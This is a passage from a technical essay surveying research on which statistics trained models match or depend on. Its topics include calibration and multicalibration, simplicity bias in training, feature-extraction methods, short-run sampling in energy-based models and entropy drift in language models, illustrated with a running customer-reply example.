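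Logistic regression can fail this test, even with unlimited data. In Błasiok and colleagues' example, half of the cases are negative and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the negatives and between −1 and 3 for the positives. The true probability of a positive case is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best one has a weight of about 1.45. At x = 0.9 it predicts 0.79, but the true probability is 0.5. The model matches the averages of its two features, x and a constant, but it can't represent the relabelling that would correct 0.79 to 0.5.

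A deep network can represent many relabellings by adding a few layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that state-of-the-art networks are often calibrated because their developers would already have taken the easy gain from such a relabelling. Their proof covers only an idealised procedure that finds the best trade-off between loss and a measure of complexity. They call the extension to ordinary gradient descent informal and speculative.

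### Calibration across many subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall and still be too confident about one group and not confident enough about another. Multicalibration requires

|E[c(x, f(x))·(y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

for every test function c in some large class. A test function can pick out a subgroup, such as customers over 60 to whom the model gives a probability of about 0.7.

The *Loss Minimization* paper uses as test functions all functions that a neural network with k nodes can compute. Its main theorem covers networks with n nodes whose population squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for that size. For any α > 0, every such network is multicalibrated with respect to these test functions, with γ = √(α + ε), for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

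The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a test function c finds a correlation β with the model's errors. Adding β·c to the prediction then lowers the squared error by at least β².
2. A network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected prediction, because it can contain both the original network and the one that computes c.
3. The lowest achievable error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with n. It can therefore drop by more than α over the next k + 2 nodes at only (k + 2)/α sizes. At any other size, a large β would contradict the assumption that the original network was nearly optimal.

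The theorem is stronger than earlier results because it doesn't require the network to be close to the truth. With k = 100 and γ = 0.1, however, there may be 10,200 unlucky sizes. The theorem would also allow an average error of up to γ/0.05 = 2 in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population, so it guarantees nothing there. Reducing γ to 0.01 lowers this limit to 0.2 but raises the possible number of unlucky sizes to 1,020,000. Błasiok and colleagues show that a penalty on network size avoids the unlucky sizes. They also stress that the theorem isn't about any particular training algorithm and doesn't mean that fairness takes no extra effort.

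If the assumptions held for a model of the customer's reaction to a reply, the model would match every average that a small network could check, including those for politeness, length and the legal footer. This list is much longer than the list of tangent features, and it depends on what is simple to compute rather than on anything the model might be optimised for.

### Does it happen in practice?

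The evidence on ordinary training is mixed. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary models with ones corrected after training, in 40,000 experiments on 8 data sets. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. It found that models already calibrated by ordinary training tend to be relatively multicalibrated too.

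Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, report that ordinary loss minimisation often isn't enough for multicalibration. Their remedy is to minimise loss once more, by correcting the trained model with a collection of small decision trees that take both its prediction and each case's group memberships as inputs. They prove that the corrected model, after rounding, has a multicalibration error of at most the square root of the sum of the loss that repeating this step would save and the loss from rounding. They can't prove that repeating the step would save little, but this was true on all of their data sets.

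In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) give the trees exactly the features that a test for multicalibration would use. They also work out which corrections such a procedure must be able to make. If it can add any multiple of a test function to all of its predictions, it ends up multiaccurate. If it can also restrict the correction to predictions within a chosen interval, it ends up multicalibrated after a single final rounding. They point out that the 2023 theorem isn't constructive, because it doesn't identify which smaller networks a given trained network is multicalibrated for.

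### Calibrated on meanings

Language models train on tokens, but most properties of interest belong to whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They define a model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely meaning. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

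They prove that this holds exactly when no confidence-dependent tilt towards or away from the most likely meaning would lower the loss. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It supposes that pre-training makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this tilt is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts generating one.

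The conjecture predicts that models that have only been pre-trained should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons step by step and can't predict its answer beforehand. The results of more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions are consistent with this. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated on direct answers, and small ones did as well as large ones. When they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it accounted for too small a share of their answers.

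Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with cross-entropy, and both were better calibrated than the third, which was trained further on human-preference data with a different loss. In the third version, the share of answers with a given meaning is no longer a good estimate of how often that meaning is correct.

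## Which statistics does a deep network come to depend on?

A model can match a statistic without using it. Suppose a network predicts whether a customer will be satisfied with a reply. In the hundred recorded replies, 90% of customers were satisfied after a polite reply and 30% after an impolite one, regardless of length. Of the 70 long replies, 60 were polite and 10 were impolite, so a network whose output depends only on politeness predicts 0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 57 satisfied customers for long replies. This matches the recorded number, even though changing a reply's length never changes the network's prediction.

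To find out what a network uses, we have to change something and see whether the output changes. Researchers have altered the statistics of the data, sampled inputs that leave a network's response almost unchanged, and compared trained weights with the gradients of the output.

### Training on copies of the data

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. The simplest statistics of a class are the mean of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels. A normal distribution with the same means and covariances as a class has the highest entropy of any distribution that matches them, so images sampled from it share those statistics with the class and as little else as possible.

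Refinetti and colleagues made one copy of the training set this way, with a normal distribution for each class. They also used two copies from image generators, which were more realistic. They trained the same network separately on the original photographs and on each copy, starting from the same weights each time, and tested it on real photographs throughout training.

| Training images | Steps during which accuracy equals that of training on photographs |
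|---|---|
| Samples from normal distributions | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, nothing in the photographs beyond means and covariances improved the network's accuracy. This doesn't show that the networks computed the same thing, since two networks with equal accuracy can misclassify different photographs.

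A single unit shows why a network comes to depend on the simplest statistics first. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the output depend on w·x. While the weights are small, the output barely varies, so the gradient for weight i depends on the data mainly through E[y·xᵢ]. If the classes are equally common, this is half the difference between the two class means of xᵢ. As the weights grow, the gradient also depends on averages of products of two inputs, and later of four.

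Suppose two measurements each differ by 1 on average between the classes, are uncorrelated within each class, and have within-class variances of 1 and 4. Early in training, the weights grow equally. Later, once the covariances influence training, the weights move towards a ratio of 4 to 1 because the second measurement is noisier. Someone who read the weights as preferences would draw different conclusions at the two stages, although the training objective never changed.

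Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and in a network pre-trained on other photographs that they then retrained. However, a simple two-layer network was more accurate after training on the normal samples than on the more realistic adversarial images, so which copy is "closer" to the data depends partly on the architecture.

### Editing the statistics of an image

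Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones during training. This gives more direct evidence about which statistics an ordinary network uses.

Their first test, "grafting", gives images of class A the low-order statistics of class B while changing the images as little as possible. For a single pixel, the edit is

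new value = μ_B + (σ_B/σ_A) × (old value − μ_A)

where μ and σ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in each class. If a pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 in birds, and 150 and 10 in aeroplanes, a value of 120 in a bird becomes 160. With many pixels, a matrix takes the place of the ratio. A network that relies on means and covariances should call the edited bird an aeroplane.

The other test, "deleting", removes higher-order information by sampling images from a maximum-entropy distribution that matches the class's low-order statistics. If the network uses only low-order statistics, it should still recognise the class.

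On CIFAR-10, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class after about 1,000 training steps. Random guessing would assign 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit would assign far fewer. On some data sets, networks early in training classified images with independently sampled pixels more accurately than real test images.

By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, accuracy on the altered images had fallen, often to below 10%. A classifier that perfectly fits its training labels matches the mean pixel values of every class, but giving an image another class's low-order statistics often no longer makes a fully trained network assign it to that class. So a network can still match a statistic after it has stopped depending on it.

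The deletion test is harder to interpret late in training. Samples with the right means and covariances look nothing like photographs, so a network may fail on them simply because they are unlike anything in its training set. For handwritten digits, where such samples are recognisable, accuracy fell very little.

Editing one statistic can also disturb others. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes training networks on data edited to give all classes the same means and covariances. The edit sometimes added information about the class to higher-order statistics, and the networks learned to use it after many passes through the data. High accuracy after such an edit therefore doesn't prove that the original higher-order statistics were enough to achieve it.

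### From single words to longer sequences

Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of short token sequences play the same role in text as averages of pixel values do in images. If each position is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token that occurs there, the average of one entry is the frequency of that token at that position. The product of two entries is 1 only when both tokens occur, so its average is the frequency of the pair. Likewise, in the customer replies, "polite" has a first-order average of 0.8, and "polite-and-long", the product of two features, has a second-order average of 0.6.

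To test language models, Belrose and colleagues generated text that matches real text in its frequencies of single tokens, or of pairs, and is otherwise as random as possible. They measured the loss of the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) on this text at many points in training. The loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 steps and rose until about step 1,000, much as it had for images, and then it fell again.

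The second fall is probably due to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text it has already read. Later in training, the largest model predicted later tokens in a sequence better than earlier ones, which suggests that it was estimating the frequencies from the sequence itself. If so, low loss on this artificial text has different causes early and late in training, and the loss alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

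In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of a natural-language data set that preserve token interactions only up to a chosen order. Their transformers' prediction error stopped falling for low-order interactions while it continued to fall for higher-order ones.

The largest comparison, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers 1,418 saved versions of language models. It compares the models' log-probabilities for words in natural sentences with n-gram log-probabilities from the training data. During training, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. The order was the same in the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Word frequency, n-gram probability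 and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities.

That figure is less informative about mechanisms than it looks. Frequent words are more likely to occur again, so any good predictor will give them higher probabilities, however it works. The same limitation applies to a second result. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) reports n-gram rules that gave the same top prediction as a transformer for 79% of tokens in a set of simple stories and 68% in Wikipedia. Because a suitable rule was chosen for each prediction, the rules describe the output well but don't show that the network applies them.

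Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how training unfolds, cites Chang and Bergen's finding that a subnetwork for predicting from the previous token forms early in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but notes that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

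### Is the order a property of the network or the data?

*Position* raises an alternative explanation for all these results. Networks might learn frequent patterns first, and in the data people collect, the frequent patterns might happen to be the ones that low-order statistics describe.

Experiments with controlled data can separate these influences to some extent. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) decompose an image into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariances and the phases carry only higher-order information. They trained a network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace, then tested it on images with phases swapped between the classes. The swap made little difference early in training but reduced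 accuracy later, so the network used amplitudes first and phases afterwards.

They then constructed two classes that have identical means and covariances and differ only in their phases. If the N inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, a single unit needs at least roughly N³ examples to learn the difference, or about 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. But if coarse patterns vary much more than fine ones, as in natural images, the number needed may grow only slightly faster than N.

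This variation is the same in both classes, so it carries no information about an image's class. A statistic can therefore make learning much faster even if the trained network doesn't use it to classify.

The statistics a network depends on also change with the amount of training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and how well the rule predicts the labels. The description stays the same length however many examples there are, but the benefit of better prediction grows with each example. They predicted that networks would move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, and networks trained on partly synthetic data did so. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the pattern of learning low-order statistics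 first from classifiers and language models to image generators.

I think the pattern is well supported as a tendency of ordinary training, though its cause is unclear. It describes only what a network is sensitive to at a given time. In these experiments, the statistics the network relied on changed while the training objective stayed the same, so we can't infer one from the other.

### Inputs that leave the response unchanged

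One can search for inputs that a network responds to in the same way and see what they have in common, without choosing in advance which statistics to alter. In *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, Finnegan and Song (2017) did this for networks that classify sequences of the DNA bases A, C, G and T.

For an input x₀, let Φ(x₀) be the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Finnegan and Song sample other sequences x from

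p(x) = q(x) exp(−β·d(Φ(x₀), Φ(x))) / Z

Here d is the distance between two sets of activations, with each unit weighted to reflect its effect on the classification. The distribution q picks each base independently, at genome-wide rates. Together they define an exponential-family distribution with base measure q, one feature d and a weight of −β. Among all distributions with the same average distance from Φ(x₀), it is the closest to q in KL divergence.

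The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an input and record its activations.
2. Choose β. At β = 0 the samples come from q, and as β grows they come to have practically the same activations as x₀.
3. Generate samples with a Markov chain, which repeatedly proposes small changes to a sequence and accepts or rejects them according to p.
4. Compare the samples with q. If the bases at a position are much less varied than under q, the network's response depends on that position.

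For the network that predicts customer satisfaction from politeness alone, we could start from a polite long reply and let q make all four kinds of reply equally likely. With a large β, nearly all the samples would be polite, but only half would be long. We could then infer that length is irrelevant, which we could not do by matching averages.

Finnegan and Song first tried a task with a known answer. They trained 30 networks to put a pair of bases in class 1 if exactly one of two conditions held: the first base is A or T, or the second base is G. Samples for the input AA had A or T as the first base and anything except G as the second. Samples for GG were GG and CG. In almost every network, the samples revealed the rule. Two standard methods, which give each base a single importance score, gave conflicting results across networks about whether a base counted for or against the class, although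 all 30 networks classified every pair correctly.

AA and GG both belong to class 1 but have different sets of samples, because the method keeps the hidden activations fixed as well as the final answer. This helps if we want to know how a network reaches its answer.

They also studied a network that recognises where the protein CTCF binds to DNA. Conventional software had found a characteristic 19-base pattern in 1,652 of the 2,500 test sequences. Maximum-entropy sampling located this pattern within four bases of the software's position significantly more often than the two scoring methods did. But sampling took 181 seconds per input, while each scoring method took less than a thousandth of a second.

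In a third network, which predicts where DNA wraps around proteins to form structures called nucleosomes, the important positions were about 10 bases apart. This regular spacing appeared only when Finnegan and Song averaged over many samples, and individual samples mostly lacked it. A sequence apparently needs suitable bases at only some of these positions to produce a similar response. Someone who saw only the average could easily conclude that the network requires the whole pattern.

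For properties of a whole sequence, such as its number of G and C bases, they use the score

δ = 1/s² − 1/σ²

where s² is the property's variance among the samples and σ² is its variance under q. Over 147 positions with a G or C rate of 38%, σ² is 147 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 34.6. If the variance among the samples were also 34.6, δ would be zero and the property would be irrelevant. If it were 20, δ would be 0.021.

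The paper judged whether a score was large by comparing it with the scores of 300 randomly constructed properties. The number of G and C bases scored in the top tenth for about 26% of the sequences, and the paper concluded that the network had learned it as a feature of those sequences. That conclusion seems somewhat generous, because a property no more important than the random ones would score in the top tenth for about 10% of sequences.

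The sampling distribution looks like a soft-optimal choice with utility −d and temperature 1/β. But Finnegan and Song chose the distance, the temperature and the starting sequence, so the network doesn't aim to produce sequences like x₀. The samples show which differences between inputs the network ignores. Showing that it has an internal goal would require evidence of what its activations are for, as well as what changes them.

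### Weights and average slopes

The remaining approach compares a network's weights with how steeply its output responds to each input. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix. Changing the input by a small step z changes the layer's output by Wz, whose squared length is zᵀWᵀWz. The matrix WᵀW therefore describes how strongly the layer passes on changes in each direction.

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) describes how strongly the final output responds:

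G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input feature at training example i. The average squared slope in a direction z of length 1 is zᵀGz. The diagonal entries of G are the average squared slopes for the individual input features, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes them as a measure of each feature's importance.

The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, after training,

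WᵀW ∝ Gˢ

for some positive power s. In other words, the layer passes on most strongly the directions that most affect the output. For later layers, one uses the slopes with respect to that layer's input.

For example, suppose a network with two linear layers scores replies as 3 × polite + 4 × long. The slopes are 3 and 4 everywhere, so G has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). If both layers have the same strength, the first has weights √5 × (0.6, 0.8) and the second multiplies the result by √5. WᵀW then has the rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2), which is exactly the square root of G. With L equally strong layers, each contributes a factor of 5^(1/L) to the total strength of 5, so WᵀW equals G to the power 1/L.

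*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves this for linear networks of any depth. The relation holds throughout training if adjacent layers start balanced. With weight decay, it eventually holds even if they start unbalanced.

For ordinary non-linear networks, the evidence is mostly empirical. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports first-layer correlations above 0.97 between the two matrices on a variety of classification tasks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the agreement is typically high but not perfect, and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

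Tansley and colleagues also give a simple exception, the function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) with inputs spread evenly around zero. A network with two hidden units can compute it only by using one unit for x₁ and the other for x₂, so WᵀW is diagonal. But each unit is active on half the inputs, and both are active together on a quarter, so G has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). No positive power of G is diagonal, so the ansatz fails even though the network computes the function exactly. A wider network can compute the same function with weights that satisfy the ansatz.

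Even where the ansatz holds, G can show that a feature such as politeness matters to the score, but not whether it raises or lowers the score. This seriously limits its use for inferring objectives. If we reverse the sign of the output, every slope changes sign but G stays the same. A network that gives polite replies high scores therefore has the same G as one that gives them equally low scores.

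### A relation that must hold when training has converged

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an identity. It applies to any layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix W, provided that the loss includes weight decay of strength λ. At a stationary point, the gradient with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂(Wh))·h(xᵢ)ᵀ = 0

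where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀ times the slope of the loss with respect to Wh is the slope with respect to h, so

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)·h(xᵢ)ᵀ

The right side of the identity is the average, over the training data, of hidden activations multiplied by slopes of the loss. As shown earlier, output weights trained with weight decay equal the leftover mismatch divided by λ, and the identity extends this result to hidden layers. In the earlier one-feature example with λ = 0.1, the weight was 0.681 and the mismatch was 0.068, so the left side is 0.681² ≈ 0.46 and the right side is 0.068 × 0.681/0.1 ≈ 0.46.

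Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the identity on networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. At convergence, the identity generally agreed with WᵀW more closely than the ansatz did. But on CIFAR-10 the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the identity is little help in explaining how features develop.

They also constructed a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the target's slopes are 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄, so the first two features dominate G. But the network must still compute x₃x₄ correctly on the rare inputs where it matters, and this takes much larger weights than computing 0.02·x₁x₂ does. After training, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the theorem's prediction and less than 0.068 with G. A feature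 can therefore account for most of a layer's weights while having almost no effect on the output for typical inputs.

A "recursive feature machine" can also use either relation to learn features without a neural network. It fits a predictor based on similarity between examples, computes one of the two matrices, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. Over 120 tabular data sets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem's matrix, 85.1% with G and 83.7% with no rescaling. On addition modulo 61, both versions reached perfect accuracy but learned different transformations of the inputs.

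Unlike G, the theorem's matrix depends on the loss, so it could in principle help to identify an unknown training objective. Someone with the network's weights and training data could compute the right side of the identity for each candidate loss. The identity would hold for the true loss and usually fail for the others. Boix-Adsera and colleagues don't propose this test, which would require a network trained to convergence with weight decay in its loss. The test would also identify only the training objective, which the developer normally knows.

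## What if a model is fitted under one distribution and run under another?

With only four kinds of customer reply, we can compute a model's averages exactly. We can't do this for photographs, because we would have to sum over all possible images. Developers therefore estimate the averages from samples, which may come from a different distribution than the model's own. Language models have a related problem, because they are trained to predict real text but in use they continue text they wrote themselves. In both cases, training can match statistics well under one distribution when we would use another to infer an objective.

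### Learning from a sampler that stops early

In an energy-based image model, the energy of an image x is −f(x), the negative of its score, so a low energy is a high score. To draw an image, developers often use Langevin dynamics, a Markov chain that repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score slightly and adds some noise:

new x = x + (s/2) × ∂f/∂x + √s × noise

If the step size s is small and the chain runs for long enough, the samples follow the model's distribution. But chains tend to get stuck near one kind of image, and training needs new samples after every change to the parameters.

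Nijkamp and colleagues therefore didn't try to run the chains for long enough. They started each chain from uniform noise, ran it for a fixed number of steps K (between 5 and 100), and updated the parameters as if the results were fair samples from the model. Let q be the distribution of images after exactly K steps. Training then settles where

E_data[∂f/∂θᵢ] = E_q[∂f/∂θᵢ]

for every parameter, so the tangent features have the same averages under the data and under q. This condition doesn't involve the distribution that the scores define, which the chain would approach only if it kept running. Nijkamp and colleagues call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". They keep the sampler, which generates realistic images, and discard the model.

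We can see the size of the error in the customer replies. Suppose a sampler starts with one of the four kinds of reply at random. At each step it flips one coin for politeness and another for length. On heads it redraws that property from the model's probabilities, and on tails it leaves the property alone. If p is the model's probability of a polite reply, the share of polite replies after K steps is

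0.5 × (1/2)ᴷ + p × (1 − (1/2)ᴷ)

Training changes the weight until this share is 0.8. With two steps, that requires p = 0.9 and a weight of ln 9 = 2.197, instead of 1.386.

| Steps in training | Weight on politeness | Weight on length | Polite replies after the same number of steps | Polite replies after a very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grows without limit | 2.197 | At most 75% | Approaches 100% |
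| 2 | 2.197 | 1.190 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.680 | 0.987 | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | 1.388 | 0.848 | 80% | 80% |
| Exact sampling | 1.386 | 0.847 | – | 80% |

With two or three steps, the sampler matches both averages, but both weights are too large and their ratio is wrong. The weight on politeness is 1.64 times the weight on length with exact sampling and 1.85 times with two steps, so we can't correct the weights by choosing a different temperature.

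### High scores for unrealistic images

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran the chain for more steps than were used in training. Realistic images became oversaturated, with much lower energy, and so much higher scores, than the training photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues report the same defect in all earlier models of this type, which use a convolutional network to compute the score.

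A high score therefore doesn't mean that an image is likely under the training distribution. If we read the scores as a utility, we would conclude that the model is optimised for garish images, which neither the training data nor the short-run sampler's output contains.

The 2020 study explains how this happens. With little noise, the chain moves almost in a straight line from its starting point towards a realistic image, and training adjusts the slope of the score so that the chain covers the distance in the available steps. The 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation:

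| Steps K | Average slope of the score | Slope × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 |

With 20 times as many steps, the slope is about 16 times smaller. The shorter runs also used more heavily blurred training images, with more added noise, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, the steepness of the score mostly reflects a setting the developer chose rather than the strength of a preference.

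Good samples don't protect against this mistake. On a set of celebrity faces, the 100-step sampler scored 23.0 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 32.7 for a generative adversarial network and 79.1 for a variational autoencoder.

If the features are fixed, the calculation behind the minimax entropy rule also applies with q in place of the true distribution. So among samplers that match the averages, the one with the highest entropy is closest to the model that maximum likelihood would have found. Nijkamp and colleagues give this as a reason to start from uniform noise, which has the highest entropy possible.

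### The match depends on the sampler's settings

*Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models* (Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory in which the chain's distribution after k steps is the model's own distribution plus a correction. The correction depends on the starting distribution, the update rule and the number of steps, and it fades once the chain has run much longer than it takes to become independent of its starting point.

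If training reaches a point where its estimated gradient is zero, the model provably reproduces the data's averages when sampled by the same process as in training, with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps. A match isn't guaranteed with any other process. If training stops earlier, the same process reproduces the averages with an error equal to the remaining gradient.

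The learned distribution is not always too concentrated, as it was for images. Agoritsas and colleagues solve the case of normally distributed data exactly. Suppose a measurement has mean zero and variance 4, and the energy is Jx²/2, so that J is a weight and the model's own variance is 1/J. After a running time k, the samples have variance

(starting variance) × exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J

Training sets this equal to 4. With k = 3, the result depends on where the chains start:

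| Starting variance | Learned weight J | Variance after a very long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.146 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.380 | 2.6 |

The data and the training rule are the same in each row, but judging by the weight, large values look less strongly disfavoured than they should in the first row and more strongly disfavoured than they should in the last. For chains that all start at zero, no valid solution exists unless k is greater than 2. Similarly, no finite weight could make the one-step sampler for customer replies reach 80% polite replies.

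Running the sampler to convergence makes the learned distribution itself match the averages, but it doesn't improve the samples' match, because short-run samples already match them. Agoritsas and colleagues find no general rule about which method does better on statistics other than the tangent features.

### Better samplers, or none

One remedy is to make the sampler converge. Nijkamp and colleagues did this in 2020 by tuning the amount of noise and using persistent chains, which start from the samples of earlier updates. With 500 steps per update, they trained what they describe as the first convolutional models whose long runs still produce realistic images. Starting from noise each time would have taken about 20,000 steps.

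Another approach is to avoid sampling from the model. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) describes two ways to do this. Noise contrastive estimation trains the model to distinguish data from samples of a known noise distribution. Score matching trains the model so that the slope of its log-probability with respect to x matches that of the data distribution. The normalising constant Z doesn't affect this slope because it is the same for every x.

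However, score matching can be unreliable for inferring objectives when the data form two separate clusters, because the slopes inside each cluster barely depend on the clusters' relative probability. The method can learn what makes an output typical of its cluster and still be badly wrong about which cluster the data favour.

Work on alternatives continues. *Deep Optimal Sensor Placement for Black Box Stochastic Simulations* (2024) compared three training methods in its own application and got the best results from energy discrepancy, a loss that requires neither slopes nor samples from the model. *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (2025) replaces the Markov chain with a sampler that can run in parallel, for semi-restricted Boltzmann machines.

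If a sampler draws from exp(f(x)/T), where T is the temperature, matching the data's averages gives weights T times as large as those from exact sampling. Without an estimate of T, we would mistake a property of the sampler for a strong or weak preference.

### Training after real text, writing after its own

A language model trained by teacher forcing predicts each token after real text. As we saw earlier, its output layer matches averages over the positions in the training data. That match holds when a single token from the model follows each real passage. When the model generates text, its second token follows its own first token, and after a few hundred tokens nearly all of the preceding text may be its own.

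Small errors in prediction can become large errors in writing, but this isn't a flaw in maximum likelihood as such. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so teacher forcing also maximises the likelihood of whole texts, and a model that predicted perfectly would write perfectly.

Suppose every sentence in a company's replies is polite, and a model trained on them gives a 1% probability to an impolite sentence after polite text. The data contain no impolite sentences, so they don't determine what the model does after writing one. Suppose it stays impolite. On real replies, its loss from this error is only 0.01 nats per sentence, and it predicts 1% impolite sentences at every position. But when it writes its own replies, the fiftieth sentence is impolite with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

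### Entropy drift

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* using a single feature, −log p(text), which is the text's surprisal under the model. Its average over real text is the usual test loss, and its average over the model's own text is the model's entropy. In the reply model, as in any exponential family with finite fitted weights, the two averages are equal.

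They didn't agree for language models. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per word. It can be read roughly as the number of plausible next words.

| Model and training data | Perplexity on real test text | Perplexity on the model's own long texts |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM, Google Billion Word | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Word | 28.1 | 34.7 |
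| GPT-2, WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the average surprisal rises from 3.17 to 4.11 nats per word. The increase grows as the model generates more text, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's entropy per word would stay constant.

A model can have a low loss per token and still have a large mismatch in a property of whole texts. Braverman and colleagues bound this mismatch for a model whose loss is within ε nats per word of the best possible. Their bound grows in proportion to √(Tε) for texts of T words, so for long enough texts it no longer limits the mismatch.

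Their correction raises each text's probability to a fitted power and renormalises, which is an exponential tilt with the text's log-probability as the feature. The best power makes entropy and loss agree again without increasing the loss. Finding that power exactly requires a sum over all possible texts, so they also give an approximation that looks one word ahead. In an experiment with an LSTM, calibration reduced the perplexity of the generated text by around 20.

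The drift also appears in newer models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of pre-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems, and found that the models' entropy again rose above their loss as they wrote. For the newer of these families, the fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger has about 26% less calibration error on text and 55% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on text.

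Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. If a model generates a token that appeared only once in its training data, it has little basis for predicting what comes next. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the frequency of the i-th most common token proportional to 1/iᵅ. The probability of generating a token seen only once in m training tokens then falls as m^(1/α − 1). For their code data, α is about 1.5, so eight times as much data would halve this probability. For text with α = 1.1, it would reduce it by only 17%. The explanation fits the measured trends reasonably well, but they note that three data sets are too few to establish it.

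Developers usually deal with the drift by suppressing low-probability tokens during generation. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, also lowers entropy. Both raise the loss on human text, and in the largest instruction-tuned models the entropy is now too low. So a deployed model may no longer match the next-token statistics of its pre-training data, even when the preceding text is real. To infer an implicit objective from its outputs, we have to include the sampling settings in our description of how it selects tokens.

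### Matching features of the model's own text

Instead of correcting one statistic after training, a developer can train a model to match many statistics of the text it writes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do this with a method they call energy-based fine-tuning. For a context c, such as a programming problem, and a completion y, the loss is

L = E_c ‖E_model[φ(c, y)] − E_data[φ(c, y)]‖²

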